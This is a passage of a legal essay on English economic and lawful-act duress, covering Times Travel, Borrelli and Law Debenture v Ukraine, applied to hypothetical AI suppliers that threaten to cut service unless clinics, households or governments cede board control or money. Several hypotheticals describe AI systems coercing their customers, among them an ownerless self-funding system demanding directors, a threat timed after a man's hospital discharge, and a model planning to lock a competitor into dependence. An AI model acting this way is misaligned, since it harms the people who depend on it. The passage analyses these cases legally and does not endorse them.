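One response is to look for the person responsible for the system. English law already has to decide whose mind counts when a company acts. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an investment manager had secretly used his company's authority to buy a large stake in another company, without the directors' knowledge. The company had a duty to disclose the purchase once it knew about it. The Privy Council held that the manager's knowledge counted as the company's, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by having directors who paid little attention. A court could apply the same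 reasoning to a supplier that lets a system send demands without anyone checking them.

But the person responsible for the system may honestly believe that its bills are accurate, though this belief is about the system in general and not about the £300,000. Companies that use ordinary billing software are in the same position, and it would be odd to accuse them of bad faith whenever the software makes a mistake. Gallaher's demand was also wrong, and it won partly because its error was honest. The supplier's position becomes much weaker once a clinic manager explains in a reply why the bill is wrong. If a human reads the reply and repeats the threat, the court can examine that person's belief. If the supplier has arranged for no human to read it, the supplier looks less like a company that made an honest mistake and more like one that does not care whether its demands are true. In the law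 of deceit, *Derry v Peek* (1889) treats a false statement made without caring whether it is true as fraud.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the Singapore court, dissented in *Quoine*. He had earlier decided *Huyton v Cremer* as Mr Justice Mance. He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. On this approach, the supplier could not keep the £300,000 if an honest manager who looked at the bill would have known it was baseless.

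This is a test of reasonableness. In *Times Travel*, Lord Justice David Richards rejected such a test in favour of one based on honesty, mainly because a court can find out what someone believed. That reason is weaker when an AI system makes the demand, because there may be no belief to find. Asking what an honest person would have thought may then be the more certain test.

The clinics might have evidence that Times Travel lacked. Companies rarely keep a written record of their reasons for weakening a customer, but an AI system may produce one. If Fable 5 had been running a real wholesaler, a court could have read its plan to lock a competitor into dependence. The record would not prove what the wholesaler's managers intended, and what a model writes does not always include the reasoning that led to its actions. But the record could show when the plan began, and the clinics' lawyers could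 ask what the managers did after they had a chance to read it.

### When the threat comes from someone else

So far the party making the threat has also been the party to the contract, but the two may be different. Suppose the AI supplier threatens to end its service unless the clinic company sells its buildings cheaply to a property fund. The company agrees, and the fund pays the price and takes the buildings.

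If the fund knew nothing about the threat, it can normally keep them. In *Talbot v Von Boris* (1911), a woman said she had signed promissory notes because of her husband's threats. The Court of Appeal held that this was no defence against the lender unless the lender had known about the duress. This is because the lender had done nothing wrong and had lent its money relying on her signature.

Later cases on undue influence also protect people when the other party should have suspected wrongdoing. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, usually by making sure a solicitor has explained the risk to her. Lord Nicholls extended this duty to any guarantee where the guarantor and the debtor have a non-commercial relationship. The clinics and their supplier have a commercial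 relationship, so the fund would probably have no duty to ask why the price was low. The clinics would have to show that the fund knew about the threat, or that the supplier was acting for the fund.

Even then they would face the same obstacle of proving that the supplier's pressure was illegitimate. They could not easily sue the supplier instead, because the tort of intimidation, which the House of Lords confirmed in *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), requires a threat to do something unlawful. If the supplier threatened only to give proper notice, and the fund was innocent, the clinics would have no claim against either.

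Who owns the service matters much less. In the reported Starlink threat, SpaceX ran the satellites, but the American government wanted the minerals and its negotiators made the threat. If two companies had done the same thing under an English contract, a party to the contract would have made the threat, and not owning the service would have been no defence. That party would only have needed to be able to get the service cut off, or to persuade the other side that it could.

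AI services often depend on a chain of suppliers like this. The clinics' supplier might have built its booking system on a model rented from a larger developer. If the developer threatens to withdraw the model unless the supplier obtains seats on the clinics' board, the supplier passes on the developer's threat. The clinics' contract is still with the supplier, and because the supplier knows about the pressure, it could not rely on *Talbot*. But it might truthfully say that it had no choice either, which could make its conduct look less reprehensible under Lord Hodge's test.

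### A system that nobody owns

The supplier might also be impossible to find. In some cases an owner exists but is hiding. People can still make a contract under English law without knowing each other's real names, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confirmed in its 2019 statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts. However, it is difficult to know whom to sue.

Courts can still act against the property. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers had encrypted the computers of a Canadian insurance company and demanded a ransom. The company's own insurer paid US$950,000 in bitcoin and traced most of it to an account on an exchange. The High Court granted an injunction to freeze that bitcoin, although nobody knew who the hackers were. The hackers' threat was plainly unlawful, whereas a claimant complaining of a lawful threat could use similar procedures but would first have to show an arguable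 case that the pressure was illegitimate.

The case is harder if the system has no owner. Suppose the company behind the booking system is dissolved and its staff leave, but the software keeps running on servers that it pays for automatically from a cryptocurrency account. It then demands the right to appoint a majority of the clinic company's board. If the directors signed, there would be no contract, because there would be no other party, and nobody would hold the right to appoint directors. The clinic company could ignore the document without claiming duress.

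This would not help the clinics much in practice. If the directors refused, the system could still stop working, and they would have nobody to sue for an order to keep it running. If they obeyed and appointed whomever the system named, each appointment would be a valid act of the clinic company, decided by its own board, and there would be no bargain for a court to undo.

To enforce rights, an AI system would need a legal person to hold them. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that some American states' business laws might let an algorithm control a company with no human members. This would be difficult under the UK's Companies Act 2006, which requires a company to have at least one member and a human director. But someone could fill these roles and follow the system's instructions. The clinics could then sue the company and question that person about his beliefs, though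 he might not have formed any.

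## Would a company that gave up control under such a threat get it back?

The clinic company would probably not get control back if the supplier had only exploited its dependence. The company could easily prove that the threat made it sign and that it had no reasonable alternative. But it would also have to prove that the pressure was illegitimate, and the outcome would depend on small differences in what the supplier did or asked for.

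### Causation and alternatives

Companies do not normally give a software supplier control of their board, and in the clinic example nobody had suggested it before the supplier threatened to leave. The minutes of the board meeting would probably prove that the threat was a significant cause of the agreement.

It would help if the directors had protested, as Tube City did in *The Cenk K*, but protest is not required. Mondaq's *Kolmar Group AG v Traxpo Enterprises Pvt Ltd* describes a 2010 case in which a methanol seller forced its buyer to pay more for a smaller quantity, and notes that a buyer who fails to protest has not necessarily paid voluntarily.

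Conduct that doesn't fit the alleged threat does more damage to a claim. In the High Court's *Al Saif Group v Robert Thomas Cable* (2022), a man claimed that he had signed a settlement under duress, but the judge thought he had not behaved like someone who expected to be arrested at any moment. A lawyer commenting on the case on JD Supra adds that courts are slow to find duress where the person was able to argue back in the negotiations. This could worry directors who had haggled over how many seats to give up. But Tube City bargained over the freight discount and still won, so trying to limit the damage should not defeat the claim.

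The supplier might argue that the directors had alternatives, such as running the clinics on paper or closing some of them, but a court would ask whether these were reasonable. In the Privy Council's *Cosimo Borelli and others v James Henry Ting and others* (2010), the liquidators could have refused Ting's terms and let the share scheme fail. The judges described the liquidators' position as a choice between two evils and held that they had no reasonable alternative, because without the scheme they had no real chance of recovering anything. The clinic company is in a similar position, since it would run out of money 7 months after refusing. The supplier would have a better argument if the company could have sold 10 clinics quickly and used the proceeds to keep the other 30 open.

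The supplier might also blame the directors for accepting 2 months' notice, but that would not help it show that the company had a reasonable alternative. Times Travel had built its business on one airline without any legal safeguards, and the airline still accepted that the agency had no reasonable alternative by September 2012.

### Board seats as the price of renewal

In the original example, the supplier has kept all its promises and demands control of the board as a condition of staying. The company loses under both tests. Lord Hodge wrote at paragraph 44 of *Times Travel* that a business may use its bargaining power to get contractual rights it does not yet have, and that a monopolist may impose onerous terms. He added at paragraph 57 that a lawful threat to end a contract could not be illegitimate without something more. The company also loses under Lord Burrows's rule, because the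 supplier isn't claiming that the clinics already owe it the seats.

The directors would probably argue that a majority of the board is an absurd thing to demand for booking software. Lord Burrows considered testing whether a demand goes far beyond what is normal in business, but rejected that test as too uncertain (paragraph 128). The demand is also less unusual than it looks, because investors who rescue a failing company often insist on choosing some of its directors, and a bank may require a new chairman before it extends a loan. A judge who accepted the directors' argument would need to explain why a lender may make such demands and a software supplier may not.

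The company could instead claim undue influence or an unconscionable bargain. Lord Burrows thought it "not inconceivable" that a company's very weak bargaining position could count as the kind of weakness that the law on unconscionable bargains covers. But these claims are not an easy alternative to duress. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the defendant in the 2021 case *Al-Subaihi v Al-Sanea* argued duress, undue influence and unconscionable bargain, and failed on all three.

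### A refund that the supplier knows it owes

Now suppose the supplier has overcharged the clinics by £4 million. Its managers know this, and one has said so in an email. The supplier cuts the service by 80 per cent, which the contract allows, and offers to restore it if the clinics give up their claim to a refund.

This case resembles *Times Travel*, except that the supplier, unlike the airline, was dishonest. The airline also made an 80 per cent cut, from 300 tickets to 60. Under Lord Burrows's test, the company can rescind the waiver and sue for its £4 million, because the supplier made it more vulnerable and then demanded the waiver in bad faith. The email is important evidence, because bad faith is otherwise hard to prove.

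Under Lord Hodge's test, the company probably would not get control back. He said at paragraph 3 that Times Travel would have lost even if the airline had made a bad faith demand, and at paragraph 57 that cutting supply as the contract allowed was not illegitimate by itself.

But the company can argue that its directors could have refused to sign if the supplier had paid the refund it knew it owed, and Lord Hodge did not fully answer this argument. Suppose the company loses £400,000 a month without the service, so that its 5 months of reserves are worth £2 million. The £4 million refund would cover another 10 months, for a total of 15. That is longer than the 14 months needed for a replacement, even if the service stopped at once.

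So the supplier weakened the company by keeping money it had no right to keep. Lord Hodge's disagreement with Lord Burrows on this point was mainly about the ticket cut, and the airline in that case honestly thought it owed nothing. At paragraph 56 Lord Hodge accepted that bad faith can matter in how a party applies pressure as well as in what it demands. If an internal message showed that the supplier had withheld the refund so that the clinics could not afford to leave, the company could argue that this was a reprehensible means of manoeuvring. The argument would be new, and a judge might answer that withholding a debt is an ordinary breach of contract.

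### A broken promise about a backup

In another version, the clinic company was planning to replace its system a year before the threat, but postponed the project because the supplier promised to keep a backup running if the main service ever ended. The supplier has now shut down the backup. It says it will also end the main service, on the usual 2 months' notice, unless the company gives up its claim for the broken promise.

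If the company had started the project when it planned to, it would now be 12 months into the 14 it needed, and the new system would be ready just as the notice ran out. The company delayed the project because it believed the supplier, so now it can't refuse.

The company had a claim worth waiving only if the supplier's promise was binding, or at least arguably so. The law firm Willans explains that in *The Cenk K* the shipowners had made no binding promise of a substitute, so the claim that Tube City gave up was about the original ship. If the backup promise was binding, a threat to keep the backup switched off is a threat to continue breaking a contract, and the company can claim ordinary duress. It needs lawful act duress only if it signed because of the threat to end the main service.

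The company should win under Lord Hodge's test. The supplier had exposed itself to a claim, misled the company into a position where it could not refuse, and used that position to escape the claim. These are the features he relied on at paragraphs 17 and 18.

Under Lord Burrows's test, the company wins only if it also proves that the supplier did not believe it had a defence. Suppose the supplier's lawyers had honestly advised that the backup promise was too vague to be binding. For two months, its managers then told the company that the backup would be restored "shortly", although they had already decided to scrap it. The company would lose under Lord Burrows's test because the supplier genuinely believed it had a defence. Lord Hodge required only the "probable or at least possible validity" of the victim's claim, together with reprehensible behaviour, so the company could still win under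 his test. Lord Burrows's test is usually more generous to victims than Lord Hodge's, but here it is stricter.

### The same broken promise, but a demand for control

Suppose the supplier makes and breaks the same promise, but instead of a waiver it demands the right to appoint a majority of the board. The company formally keeps its claim about the backup.

Neither of Lord Hodge's categories clearly covers a threat to withhold services unless a company gives up control. No one has threatened to report a crime, and his category about manoeuvring someone into a vulnerable position involves a victim with no alternative but to "waive its pre-existing rights" (paragraph 17). Lord Burrows's honesty requirement doesn't fit either, because the supplier has made no claim, honest or dishonest, about what the parties already owe each other.

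Shmilovits, in *Shades of Legality*, calls the Supreme Court's definition of illegitimate pressure question-begging. Cases like this one support his criticism, because the phrase "illegitimate means" gives a judge little help in deciding whether the supplier used them.

The company would start with Lord Hodge's statement at paragraph 3 that the boundaries of the doctrine "are not fixed". He described his categories as those English courts had recognised "to date". Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers, reads him as accepting lawful act duress in "at least two" kinds of case. So the company could bring a claim outside the existing categories, but it would have to explain why a court should extend the doctrine to cover it.

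The company could draw a good argument from Lord Hodge's judgment in Times Travel. He said at paragraph 54 that demanding a waiver is no different in principle from demanding money as the price of a contract. He was explaining why Times Travel should lose, but the comparison could also help the company. If the two demands are alike, and a court will undo a waiver obtained by reprehensible manoeuvring, it should also undo a payment or a transfer of control obtained in the same way. At paragraph 59 he suggested that CTN, which had paid a bill and waived nothing, might have recovered its payment if Gallaher had manoeuvred it into a weak position by reprehensible means.

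The company could also argue that giving the supplier control in effect waives the company's claims against it. A company's board normally decides whether the company sues, so once the supplier has appointed most of the directors, its appointees will decide whether the clinics pursue it over the backup. The agreement in *Borrelli* included a similar promise, to stop investigating Ting, and the Privy Council did not let him rely on it. A supplier that can choose the clinics' directors could end an investigation without such a promise.

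A rule that undid a waiver but upheld a demand for control would also encourage a supplier in this position to demand control, because the larger demand would be legally safer.

The supplier would answer that Lord Hodge told courts to be cautious about extending lawful act duress, especially between businesses. It would say that the victims in the waiver cases needed duress because the waiver had destroyed their only remedy, whereas the clinic company can still claim damages for the broken promise. It would also argue that if a judge undid the new agreement as well, any customer whose supplier had ever broken a promise could reopen whatever they agreed afterwards.

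The argument about damages is serious, but it depends on somebody being free to bring the claim, and the supplier now appoints the people who would decide whether to bring it. Damages would also be hard to calculate, because the loss of control over a company has no obvious price. Lord Hodge's test already limits the danger of reopening agreements. An old breach would not be enough, because the company would have to show that the supplier had used misleading assurances, or something equally bad, to put it in a position where it could not refuse.

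The supplier might also point out that it gave something new in return, because it had no duty to renew the main contract. Ting gave the liquidators nothing new and only stopped an obstruction that he should never have begun. But the shipowners in *The Cenk K* gave something new, the substitute ship, and still lost.

The company has the better argument under Lord Hodge's test, though a trial judge might hesitate to be the first to accept it. If the supplier had shut down the backup for an honest reason, such as a security flaw, and had told the clinics immediately, the company would probably lose.

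The answer under Lord Burrows's approach is harder to predict. His rule covers demands about existing debts and claims, though he said at paragraph 135 that judges could cautiously develop the idea of an unjustified demand. To apply it here, a court would need some standard other than honesty about an existing right, and he did not suggest one. The supplier would point out that he expressly protected the freedom to name a price, and the company would reply that he never considered a price extracted in this way.

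### Evidence of a director's crime

In the last version, the supplier's billing system finds that the clinics' finance director has been falsifying invoices to insurers. The supplier tells the other directors that it will go to the police unless it gets a majority of the board.

The company should win under both tests. It should not matter that neither the company nor a family member committed the crime. In *Mutual Finance* the party that escaped the guarantee was a company, and Mr Justice Porter did not limit the rule to relatives. Lord Burrows also treated the old family cases as duress, without applying his bad faith test to them. The supplier would probably also be committing blackmail, and using the clinics' data in this way might breach its duties of confidence to them.

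The result would be different if the supplier were collecting a real debt from the person who had committed the crime. In the High Court case mentioned earlier, Robert Cable had worked with the owner of the Al Saif Group in Saudi Arabia. The owner accused him of taking secret commissions on contracts that had cost the group about £4 million, and Cable signed a deed agreeing to meet the losses. The judge found that someone had threatened him with criminal proceedings. According to JD Supra, Cable still lost because he did not deny owing the money and had already offered to pay. The owner also believed he had proper grounds for both civil and criminal proceedings, and the deed settled only the civil claim. By contrast, the clinic company owes its supplier nothing, and control of the board has no connection with the false invoices.

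A threat to reveal information that is embarrassing rather than criminal is much less likely to be duress. A&O Shearman describes *Heritage Travel v Windhorst*, decided after *Times Travel*. On the facts the judge had to assume, a creditor had threatened to tell potential investors about confidential matters unless the debtor accepted its settlement terms, and the debtor believed that disclosure would wreck a financing deal. The judge called it "plainly a lawful act threat" and applied *Times Travel*. If the supplier had found only that the clinics were losing money, and had threatened to tell their bank, the company would have a weak case unless a duty of confidence made the disclosure unlawful.

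The table gives the likely results. The paragraph numbers refer to the UK Supreme Court judgment, in which Lord Hodge wrote paragraphs 1 to 61 and Lord Burrows wrote the rest.

| What the supplier did | Lord Hodge's test | Lord Burrows's test | Main paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanded control as the price of renewal | Company loses | Company loses | 44, 57, 97, 125 |
| Kept a £4 million refund it knew it owed, cut the service and demanded a waiver | Company probably loses | Company wins | 3, 56–58, 112–115 |
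| Broke its promise of a backup and demanded a waiver | Company wins | Company wins if the supplier did not believe it had a defence | 14–18, 56, 109, 112 |
| Broke its promise of a backup and demanded control | Unsettled, but the company has the better argument | Unsettled | 3, 17, 54, 59, 125, 135 |
| Threatened to report a director's crime and demanded control | Company wins | Company wins | 4–9, 89–90 |

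### When does dependence become manoeuvring?

In the backup examples, the supplier weakened the clinics with a promise it did not keep. Most customers become dependent on a supplier in more ordinary ways. They accept a discount for buying everything from one company, they get used to the system, and the staff who knew how to work without it leave. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that delegating work does not remove control while people can still replace the system, but people can lose that ability without anyone deciding to give it up.

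The clinic company can hold out for 7 months after the supplier gives notice, so it can refuse the supplier's demand as long as finding a replacement takes no longer than that. Suppose a replacement would have taken 4 months when the company first signed. The company then let its booking staff go, which added 5 months because it would have to hire and train new people. Later it moved its prescribing records into the supplier's own format, which added another 5. The company lost the ability to refuse when the booking staff left and the total rose to 9 months, before anyone had made a threat.

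Lord Burrows required the threatening party to have "deliberately created, or increased" the other side's vulnerability to the demand. Because the vulnerability has to be to the demand, making customers dependent is not enough. If it were, most of the software industry would be manoeuvring, since nearly every company hopes its customers will find it hard to leave, and some plan for it. A supplier that gives a discount to win more business makes the customer more dependent, but it is not preparing to make a demand unless it already has one in mind.

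Even a supplier with such a plan might be safe under Lord Hodge's test, which requires illegitimate means, because a discount is not illegitimate. Suppose the supplier's managers had written in year one that they would offer low prices until the clinics could not leave, and then ask for control of the board. The plan is unattractive, but they would have told no lies and broken no contract. Lord Hodge would probably have called it hard-nosed. Lord Burrows's test would treat it as manoeuvring, but the company that gave up control would still lose, because a demand for board seats is not a claim about an existing right.

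The supplier's position gets worse if it deceived the clinics in ways that made it harder for them to leave. If its account manager told the directors that they could safely let the booking staff go because the supplier always gave customers a year to move, when it had no such practice, the case starts to look like *The Cenk K*. The same is true if the supplier removed the tool for exporting prescribing records a month before making its demand and falsely blamed a technical fault.

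The case is harder if the supplier knew that the clinics could no longer leave in time and said nothing. It probably did nothing wrong, because English law does not generally require a business to warn the other side about the risks of a bargain. Lord Burrows thought that Gallaher's knowledge of CTN's weakness could take the place of manoeuvring, but only if Gallaher had also dishonestly claimed a debt.

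A court would have to infer the supplier's intention from evidence, starting with the timing. Pakistan International Airlines cut Times Travel's ticket allocation a week before Times Travel signed, so the cut was plainly part of the negotiation. A change that the AI supplier made two years before its demand would be much weaker evidence. The court would also consider whether the supplier treated all its customers alike. If every clinic group lost the export tool on the same day, the supplier probably had a technical or commercial reason, but if only this company lost it, the supplier would need to explain why.

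Internal records could settle the matter. A supplier might reasonably keep an estimate of how long each customer would take to leave, to help with pricing. A note that the clinics would now take more than 7 months to leave, followed by a plan to ask for control of the board, would be much harder to explain innocently.

A court can infer a party's purpose from its conduct, without an admission. In *Borrelli*, the trial judge found that Ting had opposed the share scheme solely to deprive the investigation of funds, although Ting never gave evidence. In *The Cenk K*, the arbitrators decided that the owners had manoeuvred Tube City, without expressly finding bad faith. The conduct in both cases was hard to explain any other way, whereas a discount nearly always has another explanation.

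### Getting the board back

Even if the company can prove duress, the agreement binds it until someone rescinds on its behalf, and directors chosen by the supplier now control the company. These directors owe their duties to the company, not the supplier, so they should not block a good claim to protect the supplier. If they did, a shareholder could ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf. By law, the shareholders could also remove the directors by a simple majority vote, but the supplier would probably have asked for special voting rights to prevent this, and it could respond by ending the service.

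The supplier might argue that the company had affirmed the agreement by continuing to work under it. The company would have a good answer while its clinics still depended on the system, because it would still be under pressure. Even after the pressure ended, delay alone might not count against it, as the Privy Council held in *Borrelli*.

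## Does it matter if those threatened are households or governments?

The clinic company and its AI supplier are both businesses, and Lord Justice Steyn and Lord Hodge aimed their warnings about lawful act duress mainly at dealings between companies. Steyn excluded protected relationships, such as that of solicitor and client, from his. Neither judge had to decide what should happen when a family or a government depends on one supplier.

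In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Hodge suggested that there might be more room for the doctrine where a threat is not commercial. He quoted Edelman and Bant, who object to using duress against commercial threats but accept that a court might more readily object to a non-commercial one, such as a threat to publish information or spread rumours about a company. He welcomed this view because judges who controlled such threats would not be interfering with Parliament's rules on unfair terms and consumer contracts.

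This helps a household less than it might seem to, because it concerns the kind of threat, not who receives it. A supplier's threat to end a family's subscription is as commercial as Gallaher's threat was. Parliament has also regulated consumer contracts in detail, so a judge who followed Lord Hodge's reasoning might leave the family to rely on those statutes.

### A soldier who had to sign or leave

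The leading case outside business is *R v Attorney General for England and Wales* (2003). R, whom the courts kept anonymous, belonged to Bravo Two Zero, an eight-man patrol that the SAS, a British special forces regiment, sent into Iraq in January 1991. Three of the men died and one escaped to Syria. Iraqi forces captured the other four, including R, and held them for 48 days, during which they tortured them. The commander of British forces in the war and two members of the patrol later published accounts of it, which the remaining members thought inaccurate.

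In October 1996 the Ministry of Defence tried to prevent more books about special forces work by requiring everyone in the special forces to sign a confidentiality contract. *AG v R* (2001), the judgment of the New Zealand Court of Appeal, records that soldiers promised for life not to disclose anything about that work without written permission. Anyone who refused would be "returned to unit". For R, the soldier in the case, that meant the Parachute Regiment, where he had never actively served. e-lawresources' *R v Attorney-General for England & Wales*, a summary for students, describes this as a considerable demotion that the army generally used as a punishment.

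R was surprised to find that the contract covered even harmless information. He asked to have someone else look at it and to take a copy away, but the army refused. He signed, but avoided his normal signature as a protest, and left the SAS about four months later. When he tried to publish a book about the patrol, the British government sued him in New Zealand.

The trial judge found duress and undue influence. The New Zealand Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the contract was valid, though it refused to ban the book and left the government to claim damages and R's profits. On R's appeal, the Privy Council also upheld the contract. Lord Hoffmann accepted that a lawful threat could be duress, so the ministry had to justify its demand even though it could move any soldier out of the SAS at will. He thought it had done so, because it reasonably believed that memoirs harmed the regiment's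 work and that a man who would not promise to keep quiet was unsuitable for it. According to *Who Dares Whinges* (2003), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, more than 96 per cent of the regiment, including R, had supported the contracts in a poll.

Lord Scott dissented. He would have set the contract aside for undue influence, because R's superiors had presented it to him and he had no chance to get independent advice.

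Gallaher and the airline could defend their demands as commercial self-interest, but the ministry needed a reason connected with the job, and it had one. If the army had threatened to return R to his unit unless he sold his house cheaply to his commanding officer, the threatened act would have been just as lawful, but nobody could have justified the demand. So the case gives some support to a person who faces a lawful threat and an unrelated demand outside business. For example, a charity might threaten to withdraw a free AI assistant from disabled users who refuse to campaign for its preferred candidate. The support is limited because R lost, and the courts have not yet undone a contract on this reasoning.

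R also had some protection that the clinics lack. The Privy Council suggested that a court could review an unreasonable refusal of permission to publish. Judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body has used its powers lawfully, does not normally apply to a private supplier. Claims against public bodies can also fail. 1 Crown Office Row's *Oliver Sanders KC successfully defends MOD decision to block special forces memoir* (2023) describes a former SAS soldier who had signed the same kind of contract. The ministry blocked his account of the 2019 attack on a Nairobi hotel, and he lost his claim for judicial review.

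### Households

In the UK, consumers have much more protection under statute than under the law of duress. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited aggressive commercial practices, meaning those that use harassment, coercion or undue influence. A trader breaks the law if such a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. If the practice is aimed at a vulnerable group, the test is its likely effect on an average member of that group.

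Coercion includes physical force but is not limited to it. Undue influence, which has a different meaning here than in equity, means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The court considers factors including the timing of the pressure, any threatening language, any exploitation of the consumer's vulnerability, and any threat to do something the law does not allow. Because a threat of unlawful action is only one factor, a lawful threat can be aggressive too.

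The European Court of Justice reached a similar view in *Orange Polska* (2019), which concerned the EU rules that the British ones are based on. A phone company's couriers brought contracts to customers' homes and expected them to sign on the spot. The court held that undue influence need not be unlawful. It also held that asking for a signature at the door was not aggressive by itself, but could become so if the courier added pressure, for example by warning that anyone who delayed would get worse terms.

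Suppose a man of 80 lives alone and pays £15 a month for an AI assistant that reminds him to take his medicines, orders his food and pays his bills. One Friday the company tells him that it will switch the assistant off on Monday unless he moves to a £60 plan and lets the company choose his energy supplier and supermarket. He agrees because he cannot set up another assistant over the weekend. He has a strong case for duress because the company knew how much he relied on the assistant, gave him three days, and asked for control over purchases that had little to do with the assistant's price. His case would be stronger still if the company's system had timed the threat to come just after he left hospital.

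The company might reply that his decision was fully informed, since he knew what he was agreeing to and what would happen if he refused. This objection has some force, because dependence takes away a person's options but not necessarily their understanding. However, in three days he could not find out what other assistants cost or whether they could take over his prescriptions, so the company had also limited his information. If it had announced the price rise six months ahead and explained how to move his records, he would probably have no claim, even if he were just as dependent.

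His remedies come from older regulations. Consumers keep the rights that Parliament gave them in 2014 until ministers use their power under the 2024 Act to make new rules on consumers' private claims. The man must show that the aggressive practice was a significant factor in his decision. He can then undo the contract within 90 days and claim his money back, possibly with a deduction for the time he used the service. Or he can keep the contract and claim a discount of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on how serious the company's conduct was. He may also be able to claim damages for distress.

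The discount is more useful to someone who needs the service. If a court thought the conduct serious enough for a 75 per cent discount, the £60 plan would cost the man £15 again and he would keep the assistant. Duress would only let him undo the bargain, and the company could then refuse to make another. To get the discount, he also does not have to prove that the company manoeuvred him into weakness or knew that its demand was baseless, so the disagreement between Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows does not affect him.

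Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term that lets a trader end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice is likely to be unfair, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The threat to switch the assistant off on Monday may therefore have been a threat to break the contract. But this only gets him longer notice, and the company could still stop serving him. If every assistant he could buy came from the same company, or if his records could not be moved, he would face the same problem a few months later.

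Few people will sue over £45 a month, but the Competition and Markets Authority can act for consumers generally. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer protection law, without first going to court. A company would therefore take a much bigger risk by making the same threat to a million households than to 40 clinics.

These consumer protections do not cover businesses, however small. A consumer is an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, business or profession, so the father and son who ran Times Travel would not have qualified. Neither would a doctor who used the same £15 assistant to run a one-room practice.

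### A government that signs a contract

A government can make contracts like any other customer. Suppose an AI supplier calculates and pays a country's state pensions. The contract is about to end, a replacement would take two years, and the supplier will renew only if the pensions ministry pays double. If English law governs the contract, the supplier is driving a hard bargain with a large customer. Nothing in *Times Travel* suggests that the ministry would do better than the travel agency did, and a judge might have less sympathy for the ministry because it could have afforded better legal advice.

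The leading decision on pressure by one state against another is the UK Supreme Court's *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023). In 2013 Ukraine issued US$3 billion of bonds, which Russia bought, in substance a loan due for repayment in December 2015. The two sides chose English law and English courts. Ukraine did not repay the loan and argued that Russia had forced it to borrow the money instead of signing an association agreement with the European Union, partly by restricting trade and threatening Ukraine's territory. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Allows Ukraine to Defend Claim Under Eurobonds* (2023) describes the case as apparently the first on duress by sanctions or threats of force against a state.

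The trustee for the bonds, suing on Russia's behalf, asked for judgment without a trial. All five judges refused, but four of them limited what Ukraine could argue. They held that trade restrictions could not amount to duress, because sanctions, embargoes and protectionism are "normal aspects of statecraft". But a threat to invade could be duress of the person or of goods, the oldest kinds, because an invasion would almost inevitably kill or injure people and destroy property. The judges left it to a trial to decide whether Russia had made such threats and what effect they had.

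The distinction also affects what each side has to prove. In economic duress, the victim must show that the pressure was a significant cause of the contract. If Ukraine proves that Russia threatened force, the trustee will have to show that the threats did not contribute to Ukraine's decision. Ukraine can still rely on the trade restrictions as background, and its case will be stronger if they made the threats of force more frightening. But UKSCBlog's *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* explains that Ukraine had to rewrite its defence to focus on the threats of force.

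Ukraine also said that the trade restrictions broke treaties with Russia. A threat to do something unlawful is ordinarily illegitimate whatever the demand. But Linklaters' *Ukraine's defence of duress exerted by Russia to go to trial* explains that the court judged the pressure only by the English law of duress, so a breach of treaty made no difference. Lord Carnwath disagreed. He thought the economic and military threats were parts of one plan, and that international law was relevant to whether one state had treated another illegitimately.

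The majority's position has a practical advantage, because English courts hear disputes about many government loans and would be badly placed to decide which embargoes were fair. But if a foreign government threatened to block the supplier from running the pension system unless the ministry signed a loan, the ministry would probably have no defence of duress, even if a treaty prohibited the threat. If the supplier made the same threat, it could not use this reasoning, since a company is not engaged in statecraft. It would have to rely on its ordinary freedom not to renew a contract, which *Times Travel* protects almost as well.

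Ukraine also argued that its constitution and borrowing limits left it, or its finance minister, without the power to sign the loan. The Supreme Court held that a state the UK government recognises has full capacity to contract in English law, and that Ukraine was bound because it had presented the minister as having authority.

British public bodies created by Parliament differ because they have only the powers it gave them. In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), trustees with a statutory power to take and build on land tried to promise a landowner that they would never use part of it in a way that cut off his access to the harbour. The House of Lords held that they could not give up a power that Parliament had granted for the public good. If the supplier demanded that a local council let it decide every planning application, the council's promise to do so would have no legal effect,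 even without duress.

Parliament does allow some delegation. Under the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, ministers can let contractors carry out certain public functions for up to 10 years at a time, and the public body can legally withdraw the authority whenever it likes. But a ministry that would need two years before it could pay pensions without the supplier may not dare to do so.

### Ministers and Parliament

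Governments exercise much of their power without making contracts. A supplier might ask a minister for a decision, such as dropping an investigation into it, which a court could then examine by judicial review. The closest example is *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008). The Serious Fraud Office had been investigating the arms company BAE Systems over sales to Saudi Arabia. Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism if the investigation continued. The director ended it in December 2006 because he feared British people would be killed.

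Two High Court judges held that the director had acted unlawfully by surrendering to a threat. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them because he had considered the danger carefully and the law allowed him to decide that it outweighed the prosecution. Like the clinics' supplier, the Saudi government had threatened to withhold help that it was not obliged to give and that the other side badly needed. An official can more easily justify giving in when losing a service would be more dangerous.

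Even armed threats do not always invalidate an official act. In the Privy Council's *Attorney-General of Trinidad and Tobago and Another v Lennox Phillip and Others* (1994), insurgents received a pardon on condition that they safely returned their hostages. According to a 1994 summary by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the duress was not of a kind that invalidated the pardon, which failed for other reasons. This makes some sense, because if courts always cancelled pardons given under threat, hostage-takers would have no reason to believe an offer of one.

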